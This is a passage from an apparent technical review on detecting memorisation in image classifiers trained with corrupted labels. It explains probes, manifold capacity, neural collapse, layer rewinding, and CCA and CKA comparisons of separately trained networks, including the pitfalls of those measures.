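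A linear probe measures how well a layer separates the classes. The experimenter freezes the network, fits a classifier that predicts classes from weighted sums of the layer's activations, and records its accuracy on other inputs. In the toy networks, a probe fitted to the training activations using the given labels puts its boundary at 0. It classifies all four held-out inputs correctly in the learning network and two of four in the memorising one. The learning network's ratio was five times as high on held-out inputs as on training inputs, yet the probe lost no accuracy, so the ratio can change without affecting predictions.

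Scoring a probe on the inputs used to fit it is misleading. If we refit the probe to the memorising network's held-out inputs and move the boundary to −0.9, it gets three of four right, though the layer has not changed. In a layer of 512 units, a linear probe can reproduce any labelling of up to 513 inputs in general position. Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes for this purpose, found that separability increases over the layers of ordinary networks. According to Ketha and Ramaswamy, Alain and Bengio deliberately left out memorising networks because they expected the probes to overfit. Ketha and Ramaswamy later examined such networks with a subspace-based probe, and *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* reports that neither this probe nor a new linear probe is better in every case.

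### How quickly separation builds up

In networks trained on true labels, the classes usually become more distinct from one layer to the next. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* measured the neighbourhood hit at each layer of a small convolutional network trained on handwritten Japanese characters and found that it rose towards the output, although a few classes were still split into several clusters there. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023) found in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* that almost all of the reduction in within-class variance happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class averages kept growing with depth. Harder datasets needed the whole network, while the shallower layers were enough for simple ones.

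*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares networks trained on clean and corrupted labels by how quickly this build-up happens. It uses the nearest-class-centre rule, which averages each class's activations in a layer and assigns every input to the class with the closest average. The effective depth is the first layer at which this rule misclassifies no more than a chosen share of inputs, such as 1%.

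The researchers trained ten-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 75% of the labels corrupted. With up to 10% corruption, the networks fitted their training labels perfectly, and the nearest-class-centre rule also worked perfectly in the last hidden layer. That layer therefore could not distinguish corrupted training labels from clean ones, but the intermediate layers could. Effective depth was 5 with clean labels and 10 with slightly corrupted ones. (The text gives 2% corruption for this comparison, although the lowest non-zero setting it lists is 10%.)

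This comparison is useful because it needs only the training inputs and their given labels. *Neural Collapse*, a review by Kothapalli, Rasromani and Awatramani (2022), discusses a generalisation bound which assumes that, up to a margin, fitting a dataset with more random labels takes at least as much depth as fitting one with fewer. But a large effective depth doesn't by itself show memorisation, because Parker and colleagues found that difficult data with correct labels also needs more layers. The network must therefore be compared with one of the same design, trained on the same images with clean labels.

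### The same images under two sets of labels

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, by Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, tracks how class separation changes across layers and during training. They trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, three standard image classifiers, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They also trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Their main results come from VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with a corruption degree of 50%. Training stopped after 1,000 passes or once accuracy on the training labels exceeded 99%. On Tiny ImageNet, the network had memorised only part of the corrupted data by then.

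The analysis treats four sets of examples separately. Unpermuted examples are training images that kept their true labels. Permuted examples are training images whose labels were redrawn at random, and they are grouped by those random labels. Restored examples are the same images as the permuted ones, but grouped by their true labels. Test examples are held-out images with true labels. Because the permuted and restored sets contain identical activations, any difference between them comes only from the grouping.

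For each class and layer, the researchers treated the activations of 50 randomly drawn examples as a cloud, which they call a manifold. They then measured how easily flat boundaries can separate the 100 clouds. If each class is randomly assigned to one of two groups, a single flat boundary can nearly always put every cloud wholly on its own group's side when there are many dimensions, but this works less often as the number of dimensions falls. Manifold capacity is the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions at which it works for about half of the random assignments.

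If the activations have no class structure, each dimension can hold about two points. With 50 points per class, capacity is 2/50 = 0.04, and separating 100 classes takes 2,500 dimensions. If every class shrinks to a single point, capacity rises to 2, and 50 dimensions are enough.

Capacity depends on three properties of the clouds. The manifold radius describes a cloud's size, and the manifold dimension describes how many directions it spreads in. Both give most weight to the points that constrain the boundary. Centre correlation describes how closely the clouds' centres line up. Capacity is higher when all three are small. For round clouds at random positions, with radius R and dimension D, theory gives

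1/α = ∫ φ(t) · (R√D − t)² / (R² + 1) dt,

where α is capacity, φ is the standard bell curve and the integral runs from −∞ to R√D. With R = 1 and D = 10, capacity is about 0.18. Halving the radius raises it to about 0.36, and halving the dimension instead raises it to about 0.33. Real clouds are neither round nor randomly placed, so Stephenson and colleagues used a version that corrects for correlated centres. They checked its predictions against capacities found by direct search.

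They compared the pass with the highest test accuracy, which they call the best epoch, with the end of training. In the late layers of VGG-16, the four sets behaved as follows:

| Examples | Labels used for grouping | Capacity at the best epoch | Capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | True, also used in training | Rises with depth | Still rises with depth |
| Permuted | Random, used in training | Stays near 0.04 | Rises sharply |
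| Restored | True, not used in training | Rises with depth, like test | Falls below its best-epoch level |
| Test | True | Rises with depth | Follows a similar trend to restored |

At the best epoch, the network had learned features that grouped the mislabelled images by their true classes, and it classified many of them correctly, even though every update pushed it towards the random labels. By the end of training, the late layers had regrouped these images by their random labels, and the radius and dimension of the permuted clouds had fallen in the same layers.

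Early layers changed very little. The restored and test curves diverged from the unpermuted curve only after layer 14 of 21, counting pooling steps, and the permuted capacity rose significantly from layer 16. Any network that has fitted its labels will show some such rise near the output. The sharp onset and the nearly unchanged early layers are more informative because fitting the labels doesn't require either.

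The UMAP plots show the same reversal. In the last layer at the best epoch, the ten classes shown formed separate groups for unpermuted, restored and test images, but were mixed for permuted images. By the end of training, the permuted images were grouped by their random labels and the restored images no longer separated by class. In layer 15, however, the restored images still showed some separation then, and the permuted images showed no sign of memorisation.

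### Why the true classes separate first

Stephenson and colleagues think early layers barely change because randomly labelled examples cancel one another out early in training. A fading training signal, or gradient, does not seem to be the cause, because the gradients they measured did not vanish in those layers.

The gradient has one part that depends on the labels and one that doesn't. For a weight connecting unit β of the last hidden layer to the score for class c, the label-dependent part is, up to its sign, the average over all training inputs of

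(1 if the given label is c, otherwise 0) × (activation of β − average activation of β).

If many ships activate β more than the average image, correctly labelled ships all push the weight in the same direction. Images randomly labelled "ship" activate β sometimes more and sometimes less than average, so their pushes nearly cancel. The remainder shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples. The label-independent part is also small at the start, when the network gives all classes nearly equal probability.

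The derivation assumes that the weights are still near their random starting values and that every update uses the whole dataset. Gradients measured in VGG-16 matched the prediction. Early in training, correctly labelled examples contributed far more to the label-dependent part of the gradient than examples with permuted labels did, but the two groups contributed similar amounts in the final phase. The cancellation argument therefore explains why learning comes first, but not why memorisation later appears so abruptly at a particular depth. Stephenson and colleagues describe this abruptness as unexpected and leave it for further study.

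### Rewinding the late layers

If late layers have regrouped the images, restoring those layers' earlier weights should recover some of the lost accuracy. To test this, Stephenson and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained for 1,000 passes and reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier pass. The other layers, including the three fully connected layers at the end, kept their final weights.

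Rewinding the last convolutional layer produced a network with more than 90% of the test accuracy of the best network obtained by stopping training early. Rewinding early layers brought no such gain, since test accuracy only approached its final level as the rewinding point moved later in training.

In ResNet-18, rewinding either of the last two layers had an effect, and the final one worked best with its random starting weights. Rewinding AlexNet's last layer recovered a significant fraction of the lost test accuracy. These interventions are stronger evidence than the capacity curves because they change the network's predictions. They show that changing one late layer can undo much of the harm from memorisation, but not that the layer alone stored the random labels. Researchers still dispute whether memorised examples are stored mainly in late layers.

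The capacity results were similar across corruption degrees from 0% to 100%. In the first layer, the unpermuted, restored and test sets did not differ significantly at any corruption degree. In the last layer, capacity on test examples decreased as corruption increased. AlexNet separated the permuted images less clearly than the larger networks and took many more passes to memorise them.

Two other experiments show how far the depth pattern depends on the setting. In a fully connected network trained on artificial clouds of points, permuted examples began to separate after layer 2, so "late" does not mean a fixed number or fraction of layers. On Tiny ImageNet, test examples had a more favourable geometry in many layers than even the correctly labelled training examples, probably because the test images were easier. A difference between training and test separation can therefore come from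 the images themselves.

Stephenson and colleagues also varied the width of ResNet-18 at 10% label corruption. As networks grow, test accuracy can worsen before it improves again, a pattern called double descent. At the end of training, the manifold dimension of test images fell, then rose, then fell again as width increased. Radius and centre correlation changed steadily in one direction, so a measure of overall cluster size would not have shown these reversals.

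### Probing for colours and shapes

Probes can predict properties other than class. In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) also predicted simple properties of the images, such as how much blue they contained. These properties come from the pixels and don't depend on the labels the network trained on, so researchers don't have to choose between true and given labels when probing for them.

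The researchers first used class probes on a fully connected network trained on MNIST and a small convolutional network trained on ten ImageNet classes. They compared each network untrained, trained with 40% random labels and trained on true labels. Training made the classes easier to separate on held-out images.

They then trained InceptionV3 on 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 categories, once with true labels and once with entirely random ones. From an early block of layers, they predicted 11 colour properties and six texture properties. The table gives the mean squared prediction errors for four of them on 376 images that they had not used to fit the probes:

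| Network | Cyan | Orange | Texture energy | Texture correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 200,000 | 700,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Memorising | 0.032 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Learning | 0.070 | 0.21 | 0.030 | 0.08 |

The probes predicted these properties almost as accurately from the network trained on random labels as from the one trained on true labels. For cyan and texture energy, their errors were smaller in the memorising network. During training, the probes explained markedly less of the variation in some properties, including orange and red, in the memorising network, but for others, such as green and blue, the difference was not significant. A memorising network's early layers can therefore contain ordinary visual features. Graziani and colleagues infer that these features help the network fit the random labels, but the probes do not test whether the network uses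 them.

The experiment most relevant to depth used a fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained on MNIST with corruption ranging from none to complete. Probes predicted shape properties such as a digit's area. Corruption did not affect the probes' performance in the first layer, but the deeper the layer, the more corruption reduced the share of variation they explained.

This result agrees with the capacity results from Stephenson and colleagues, although it measures something else. A late layer could lose information about a digit's area because it has arranged the images by random label, or by any label for which area is irrelevant. The increase with corruption supports the first explanation. Graziani and colleagues suggested using class probes at each depth to confirm it.

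### Classes that shrink to points

Neural collapse describes what commonly happens in the last hidden layer when training continues after the network has fitted every label. Papyan, Han and Donoho identified four related changes in 2020:

1. The activations of training inputs with the same label converge on their class average, so NC1 falls towards zero.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and point as far away from one another as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(K − 1), which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees.
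3. The output weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The network's prediction comes to match the nearest-class-centre rule.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, showed that this tidy arrangement also develops in sufficiently large networks when all the training labels are random, so it does not by itself show that a network has learned. A memorising network can gather a ship, two frogs and a dog into almost the same point because all four were labelled "cat".

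The theory gives a reason to expect this. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified model that treats the last hidden layer's activations for each training input as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any values. The training objective then includes the labels but not the images, so true and random labels with the same number of inputs per class lead to the same best arrangement of activations. Both toy networks in the earlier six-input example had the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which are already collapsed in this sense.

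Real networks do have to compute the activations from images, and this limitation shows on held-out inputs. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) measured how much label noise spreads out the activations of these inputs. They took two classes each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and redrew labels at random with probabilities from 2.5% to 40%. They measured separation in a small feature layer that followed nine hidden layers of 2,048 units each.

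They calculated NC1 on held-out images with true labels and called the result dilation. To measure memorisation, they took each training image with a redrawn label, calculated the distance between its activations and the average activations of held-out images of its true class, and summed these distances. An image of a ship adds a lot to the total if the network has moved it far from other ships to fit the label "frog".

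The square root of dilation rose roughly in a straight line with memorisation, as long as memorisation was not large. Both quantities increase with label noise, so this relation alone could reflect the amount of noise. Comparing two training objectives provides better evidence. Standard training aims for 100% confidence in the given label, while label smoothing, as the researchers set it, aims for 95% with two classes. At the same noise level, networks trained with label smoothing memorised less, yet their results lay on the same line as those of standard training. Dilation therefore depended on how much the network had memorised, whichever of these two objectives it used.

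Nguyen, Levie and colleagues explain the relation between memorisation and dilation by noting that a mislabelled ship still looks like other ships. To fit the wrong label, the network must place that ship far from similar ones. This disrupts how it represents ships in general, so new ships end up more scattered. Two other training objectives produced different relations, so a given level of dilation does not always indicate the same amount of memorisation. The researchers' mathematical model covers only two classes, assumes the straight-line relation and ignores the memorisation of correctly labelled examples. Experiments with more classes gave similar curves at low to moderate noise.

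Representations of held-out inputs may not collapse completely even without label noise. Galanti, György and Hutter found in 2021 that neural collapse extends to test inputs and even to new classes, but Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran concluded in 2022 that it occurs only on training data. So an NC1 above zero on held-out inputs is weak evidence of memorisation unless the same network trained on clean labels has a clearly lower value.

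### What remains after collapse

A very small separation ratio can also hide structure that the class averages do not capture. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs of dissimilar classes, such as airplanes and dogs. They trained ResNet-18 on the five pair labels until neural collapse had produced five clusters in the last hidden layer.

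Inside each cluster, images from the same original class were still closer together than images from different classes. A t-SNE plot showed two clear groups that remained after 1,000 passes. The small variation left after collapse still separated airplanes from dogs, even though the network had never received labels that distinguished them.

To measure how much information this variation held, Yang and colleagues used t-SNE and an automatic clustering method to divide each of the five clusters in two. They then fitted a linear probe to the ten groups and tested it on CIFAR-10's test images. The clustering did not label the groups, so they tried every possible matching to the original classes and reported the best result. The probe reached over 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

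A second experiment split every class at random into two, which gave 20 labels. This is closer to the random-label experiment, because an image shows which original class it belongs to but not which half. The activations first formed ten clusters and later moved towards 20. By the end, the network had fitted the arbitrary split, but the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

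Yang and colleagues found this structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay. It also depended on how different the merged classes were. When they used CIFAR-100's official groups of related classes, the network left bicycles mixed with motorcycles but separated both from buses.

The training labels in these experiments were still related to the original classes, so the results do not show how much of the original class structure survives when labels are random across all classes. They do show that NC1 alone is not enough to establish that a layer has discarded the true classes. A better check would be to test whether images that share a training label in a memorising network still form groups by true label.

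### Choosing the layer, inputs and labels

For a learning network and a memorising twin with the same design and images, class separation gives quite different evidence depending on where and how we measure it:

| Layer | Inputs | Labels | Usefulness for telling the twins apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden | Training | Given | None once both have collapsed |
| Early | Held-out | True | Little, since corruption barely changes these layers |
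| Intermediate | Training | Given | Good, since the clean-label network separates its classes earlier |
| Late | Mislabelled training | True and given | Good, since the grouping shifts from true to given labels |
| Late | Held-out | True | Good, since memorisation spreads the true classes |

The most direct way to compare the two networks is to measure class separation in their late layers, using held-out inputs and true labels. Unlike test accuracy, this can show the layer where separation begins to decline, and so suggest which layer to rewind.

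Comparing the true and given labels of mislabelled training images reveals the most about how the network has treated those images. Researchers can do this when they have corrupted the labels themselves, but in ordinary data they would first have to find the mistakes.

Only the intermediate-layer measurement works without true labels for the network under test. It still needs a matching network, trained on reliable labels for the same images or a very similar set, to show how early the classes should separate.

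## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representations?

Researchers can train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and measure how similarly their layers represent the same inputs. Unlike measuring class separation, this comparison needs no further labels. If a network learns by finding structure that is really in the images, networks with different starting weights should find much the same structure. Random labels don't correspond to any such structure, so each memorising network might fit them differently. Experiments mostly support this for late layers, but the result depends on which inputs researchers use and how they score similarity.

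### Why units have no counterparts

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but swaps two columns of its representation. A layer of three units has six equivalent orders, and for a layer of 512 units, the number of orders has more than 1,000 digits.

Two networks usually differ by more than the order of their units, so pairing each unit with its closest match doesn't solve this. Suppose network 1 has two units whose activations on four images, after subtracting each unit's average, are a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). Network 2 has the units a + b = (2, 0, 0, −2) and a − b = (0, 2, −2, 0). No unit in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other. But half the sum of network 2's units is a, and half their difference is b, so the next layer could compute the same weighted sums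 from either network.

In 2015, Li and colleagues tried to pair units across networks to maximise their correlations. In 2018, Wang and colleagues looked for groups of units that could reproduce each other's activations through weighted sums. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) reports that Wang and colleagues found only very small matching groups in intermediate layers. The measures now commonly used compare whole layers instead.

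### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of units that two layers have in common. It has three steps:

1. Run the same inputs through both networks, record the two layers, and subtract each unit's average from its column.
2. Choose one set of weights for the units of the first layer and another for the units of the second, so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁.
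3. Repeat to obtain ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, requiring each new weighted sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its layer. The process ends when the smaller layer has no directions left.

A singular value decomposition finds all the correlations at once. They are the singular values of Σ₁₁^(−1/2) Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂^(−1/2), where Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ are the covariance matrices of the two layers and Σ₁₂ is the matrix of covariances between them.

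For the two networks above, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 1, because weighted sums of network 2's units reproduce a and b exactly. More generally, CCA gives the same correlations if we replace a layer's units with any reversible set of weighted sums of them. This property suits neural networks, since the next layer begins by forming weighted sums of those units.

The simplest overall score is the average of the correlations, but it gives directions in which a layer barely varies the same weight as those in which it varies most. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that this matters in practice. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and many correlations were still changing long after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled early remained stable, while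 the 100 least settled ones kept drifting. They concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise that the network did not need.

They therefore weighted each correlation by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. Let hᵢ be the i-th weighted sum from the first layer, written as a list of values over the inputs and scaled to length 1, and let zⱼ be the activations of unit j over the same inputs. The weight αᵢ is proportional to

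Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, the projection-weighted distance is

d = 1 − Σ αᵢρᵢ.

For example, suppose one layer has units 3a and b, and another has units a and c, where c = (1, −1, −1, 1). Both layers contain the direction of a, so ρ₁ = 1. Since b and c are uncorrelated, ρ₂ = 0. In the first layer, a's direction has a total overlap of 6 with the units and b's direction has 2, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The distance is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, whereas the plain average would give 0.5. With weights from the second layer, where both units are equally large, the distance is 0.5. The measure is therefore not symmetric, and researchers have to choose which layer to take the weights from.

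### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score behind the bright squares in heatmaps that compare layers, takes the size of the activations into account from the start. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for comparing networks, mostly in its linear form. If X and Y are two layers' representations after centring, with one row per input, then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

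where ‖ ‖ means squaring every entry of a matrix, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The matrix YᵀX holds the product of every unit in one layer with every unit in the other. The formula gives the same result as multiplying the two layers' similarity matrices entry by entry, adding the products, and scaling the total so that identical matrices score 1.

When each layer has a single unit, with activations x and y, the formula reduces to

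CKA = ⟨x, y⟩² / (⟨x, x⟩⟨y, y⟩).

For x = (1, 1, −1, −1) and y = (2, 2, −2, −2), CKA is 8² / (4 × 16) = 1. Both units separate the first two inputs from the last two, and doubling the activations doesn't change CKA. For x = (1, 1, −1, −1) and y = (1, −1, 1, −1), the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to 0, so CKA is 0. Here the second unit groups input 1 with input 3, and knowing how one unit divides the inputs doesn't help predict how the other does.

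When layers have more than one unit, CKA gives more weight to directions with larger variation. It is 0.70 for the layers (3a, b) and (a, c), but falls to 0.50 if we replace 3a with a. The CCA correlations are 1 and 0 in both cases. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should reflect this change in scale, because networks with different starting weights tend to share their largest directions of variation.

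One test of the measures used ten convolutional networks of identical design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Each layer in one network was matched to the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time and projection-weighted CCA only 11.1%. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well. The convolutional result counts heavily against projection-weighted CCA, although identifying a layer's depth is a different task from telling learning networks from memorising ones.

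### Five learning networks and five memorising ones

Morcos and colleagues used the projection-weighted distance to compare learning and memorising networks. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, five on true labels and five on random labels, until all had almost no training error. All ten had the same design, with eleven convolutional layers. The five memorising networks shared one set of random labels, so differences in the labels could not explain differences between them. The researchers then measured the distance between every pair of networks at each layer, with 10 pairs within each group and 25 between the groups.

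On the training images, early layers were about equally similar in all pairings. In later layers, the learning networks were substantially more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were as different from each other as they were from the learning networks, even though they had all fitted the same labels. Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) suggests that there are many ways to memorise the training data but fewer to learn a solution that generalises.

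The learning networks' later layers also remained well apart, so even these networks did not all arrive at the same representation. Whether the difference between the groups appeared depended on the measure. It did not appear with cosine or Euclidean distance, which can be large even when one layer is an invertible linear transformation of the other. Unweighted CCA showed the broad pattern but did not show that the learning networks grew more similar again in the final two layers.

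The result changed at the softmax, the last step, which turns class scores into probabilities. On training images, the networks within each group, memorising or learning, gave nearly identical outputs, as they must when they have all fitted the same labels. On test images, only the learning networks still gave similar outputs.

Training images could hide the difference in the last hidden layer too. After neural collapse, two memorising networks with the same random labels would arrange the training images in matching ways, so their representations would be nearly identical under both CCA and CKA. Morcos and colleagues still found large distances in late hidden layers on training images, but held-out inputs are safer.

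### A correlation that came from width

In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues gave every network true labels and varied the width, from a quarter of the usual number of filters per layer to seven times as many. They again trained five networks of each size. Wider networks were closer to one another and more accurate on test images, with a correlation of −0.96 between CCA distance and test accuracy. This correlation does not show that the distance measures how much a network has memorised, because all the networks were trained on true labels.

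They suggest that the distance, which they computed from training data alone, could predict test accuracy without a validation set. The experiment supports this only for networks that differ in width, and greater width could make networks both more accurate and more similar without either causing the other. Wider networks were slightly more similar even before training, with the distance falling from about 0.67 to 0.63 as width increased. Among trained networks it fell from about 0.47 to 0.28, so most of the effect comes from training.

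Learning rate also affects the distance between networks. Based on their distances at the eighth layer, 200 networks of the same design trained on true labels formed five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates. Many networks in different clusters had similar test accuracy. A large distance between two networks may therefore reflect only different training settings.

### "One way to learn, N ways to memorise"

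Gu and Tresp (2019) gave the best-known summary of this contrast in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, concluding that networks have one way to learn and N ways to memorise. They compared the networks' outputs, not their hidden layers.

Their method starts with an image that one network strongly assigns to a class, and checks whether a second network agrees. To keep the images realistic, they trained a generator to turn lists of 100 random numbers into pictures like those in CIFAR-10. They then adjusted the 100 numbers over 1,000 steps to make the first network's score for a chosen class as high as possible. If xⱼ is the resulting image for class j, and f¹ and f² are the two networks' class probabilities, the dissimilarity over C classes is

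(1/C) Σⱼ KL(f¹(xⱼ) ‖ f²(xⱼ)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and increases the more they differ. For each class, Gu and Tresp repeated the procedure from 100 random starting points.

They used two VGG11 networks with different starting weights, one slightly larger VGG13 and one ResNet32. All four reached 100% training accuracy on true labels, and a second set of four reached it on random labels. The first VGG11 in each set supplied the images, so each half of the slogan is based on three comparisons. Dissimilarity was very low between the networks trained on true labels, even between VGG11 and ResNet32, but high between those trained on random labels, even between the two VGG11 networks. It rose gradually as they increased the share of random labels. Adding weight decay or data augmentation did not make the memorising networks more alike.

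The slogan's claim that there is "one way to learn" goes further than this evidence. The method picks images that the first network is very sure about, such as a typical ship, which any good classifier is likely to recognise. Networks can agree on such images and still represent them differently, as Morcos and colleagues found in late hidden layers. The other half of the slogan has better support, because the memorising networks had all fitted the same labels and still disagreed about newly generated images.

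Gu and Tresp also compared how training progressed in ten VGG11 networks on each set of labels. Training accuracy and gradient size followed similar curves across the networks trained on true labels, but the curves differed visibly across those trained on random labels. Gu and Tresp guess that random labels create many points where training can go in different directions, but they did not test this.

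### Twenty networks per condition

Attri and Guth tested whether networks' outputs agree, using larger groups of networks and ordinary test images. They trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with one shared set of random labels, and 20 with images of random pixels. The networks within each group differed only in their starting weights.

They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For M networks with class probabilities p₁ to p_M, and p̄ the average of those probabilities, it is

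JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Attri and Guth use a scale on which complete uncertainty among ten classes is 10. If two networks are both certain that an image shows a ship, the average is also certain and JSD is 0. If one is certain of "ship" and the other of "frog", the average is split evenly between two classes, and JSD is about 3. Subtracting the individual entropies means that networks which are all equally unsure do not count as disagreeing.

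With true labels, the networks disagreed little throughout training, on both training and test images. With random labels, their predictions on training images diverged for a while and then became almost identical, while their predictions on test images became more confident and differed more. The final agreement on training images is uninformative because all 20 networks had to give the same answers to fit the labels, and Attri and Guth's early-stopping rule also required this agreement.

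Because memorising networks disagree on test images, they cannot all be giving each new image the label of the closest training image and measuring closeness in the same way. If they were, their predictions would match. Gu and Tresp make a similar point about nearest-neighbour classifiers, which always give the same answers once the training data and settings are fixed.

Attri and Guth also calculated how much 20 equally confident networks would disagree if each network's top class were random. The networks trained on random pixels came close to this level on new random-pixel images. Those trained on photographs with random labels disagreed somewhat less, which might mean that they learned some shared visual structure. However, Attri and Guth offer the calculated level only as a reference, not as a statistical test, and they also report that predictions for test images were spread evenly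 over the classes when they varied the starting weights.

Attri and Guth cite Jiang and colleagues (2022), who found that disagreement between separately trained networks closely tracks their error on new data. This is useful for anyone who has held-out inputs but doesn't trust their labels, because measuring disagreement takes only the inputs. Comparing hidden layers can also show where in the network the disagreement begins, but comparing outputs is simpler if the only question is whether the networks generalise.

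All of these methods require retraining the same design on the same data several times, ideally with the same settings, so none can assess a single finished network. Retraining is quick for small networks, and Attri and Guth's 60 networks took about four hours on one graphics processor. It is seldom practical for a very large model or one whose training data is not public.

### More units than inputs

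Comparing hidden layers also requires enough inputs. With four inputs, centred activations can vary in only three directions, because each unit's four values must add up to 0. If each layer has two units whose centred activations are linearly independent, the layers always share at least one direction, so ρ₁ is 1 whatever the networks do. With three such units in each layer, every correlation is 1 and the CCA distance is 0.

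Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that any similarity score unchanged by every invertible linear transformation of a layer's units becomes uninformative once the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Projection weighting does not solve this, because the correlations it averages are all 1. Convolutional layers easily reach this size. The first layer in Morcos and colleagues' networks has 64 filters, which can produce up to 65,536 values on a 32-by-32 image, more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's responses over all positions, which left at most 512 values per image but discarded where in the image the filter had responded.

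CKA scores are also inflated when there are few inputs relative to units, though the measure does not break down completely. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices as units increasingly outnumber inputs. For two layers of p independent random units and n inputs, the expected score is roughly p/(n + p). With 512 units, that is about 0.05 for 10,000 images but 0.84 for 100. A CKA of 0.8 from a small sample could therefore come from two unrelated layers.

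A corrected version fixes this when the units are fixed and only the inputs are sampled. If the units are also sampled, as in brain recordings, the corrected estimate can be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular corrected estimate can then become arbitrarily small even when the representations match perfectly, and proposes a further correction.

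Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimate of CKA can be free of bias. They study a related distance that avoids the problem. If S(X, Y) is the unscaled similarity in CKA's numerator, adjusted for the number of inputs and units, CKA divides it by √(S(X, X) · S(Y, Y)), while their squared distance is

S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y).

The measure Xiong and colleagues discuss has an unbiased estimate. The estimate's error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that the measure is better than CKA in general. Unlike CKA, it changes when all of a layer's activations double, so two networks could be far apart by this measure only because one has larger activations.

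### How CKA can mislead

An outlier that two layers share can push CKA close to 1, as input 3 did in the six-input example used to explain stripes and blocks. An outlier in only one of the layers has the opposite effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens if we copy a layer and move a single input further and further away in the copy. With n inputs, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

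1/(n − 1) × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D,

where ‖x‖² is the squared size of the moved input's original activations, the average is over all inputs, and D is roughly the number of directions in which the layer varies. For a single unit with activations (1, 1, −1, −1), the limit is 1/3. For 10,000 inputs that vary in 100 directions, it is about 0.001 if the moved input was of average size, even though the other 9,999 have not moved.

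Moving a whole class has a similar effect. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and shifted one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original layer fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier was still right on more than 90% of the images in both versions. A memorising network and a learning network could therefore have a low CKA partly because the distances between their clusters differ, and not only because they group the images differently.

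Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. They made all its layers look alike, or made the heatmap of its layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. Accuracy was originally 85.9% and stayed at or above 85.3% in these cases. They note that such changes need not arise in ordinary training, and they advise using several measures together.

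A high similarity score in early layers does not establish that two networks have learned the same features. Morcos and colleagues suggest that early layers are similar because all the networks need edge detectors and other simple features. But Davari and colleagues compared a learning network with a memorising one and with an untrained one, and found fairly high CKA in the early layers in both cases, although the filters looked drastically different. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, but they used different networks from Davari and colleagues, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

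Low scores in late layers are also ambiguous. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how far irrelevant noise can reduce CKA between two otherwise identical representations. If the shared part varies in k directions over P inputs, strong noise in one copy can reduce CKA to around √(k/P), about 0.03 for 10 directions and 10,000 inputs. Two memorising networks might therefore have much in common and still score low because each adds a lot of variation specific to individual images. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), unequal scaling and duplicated units also change CKA.

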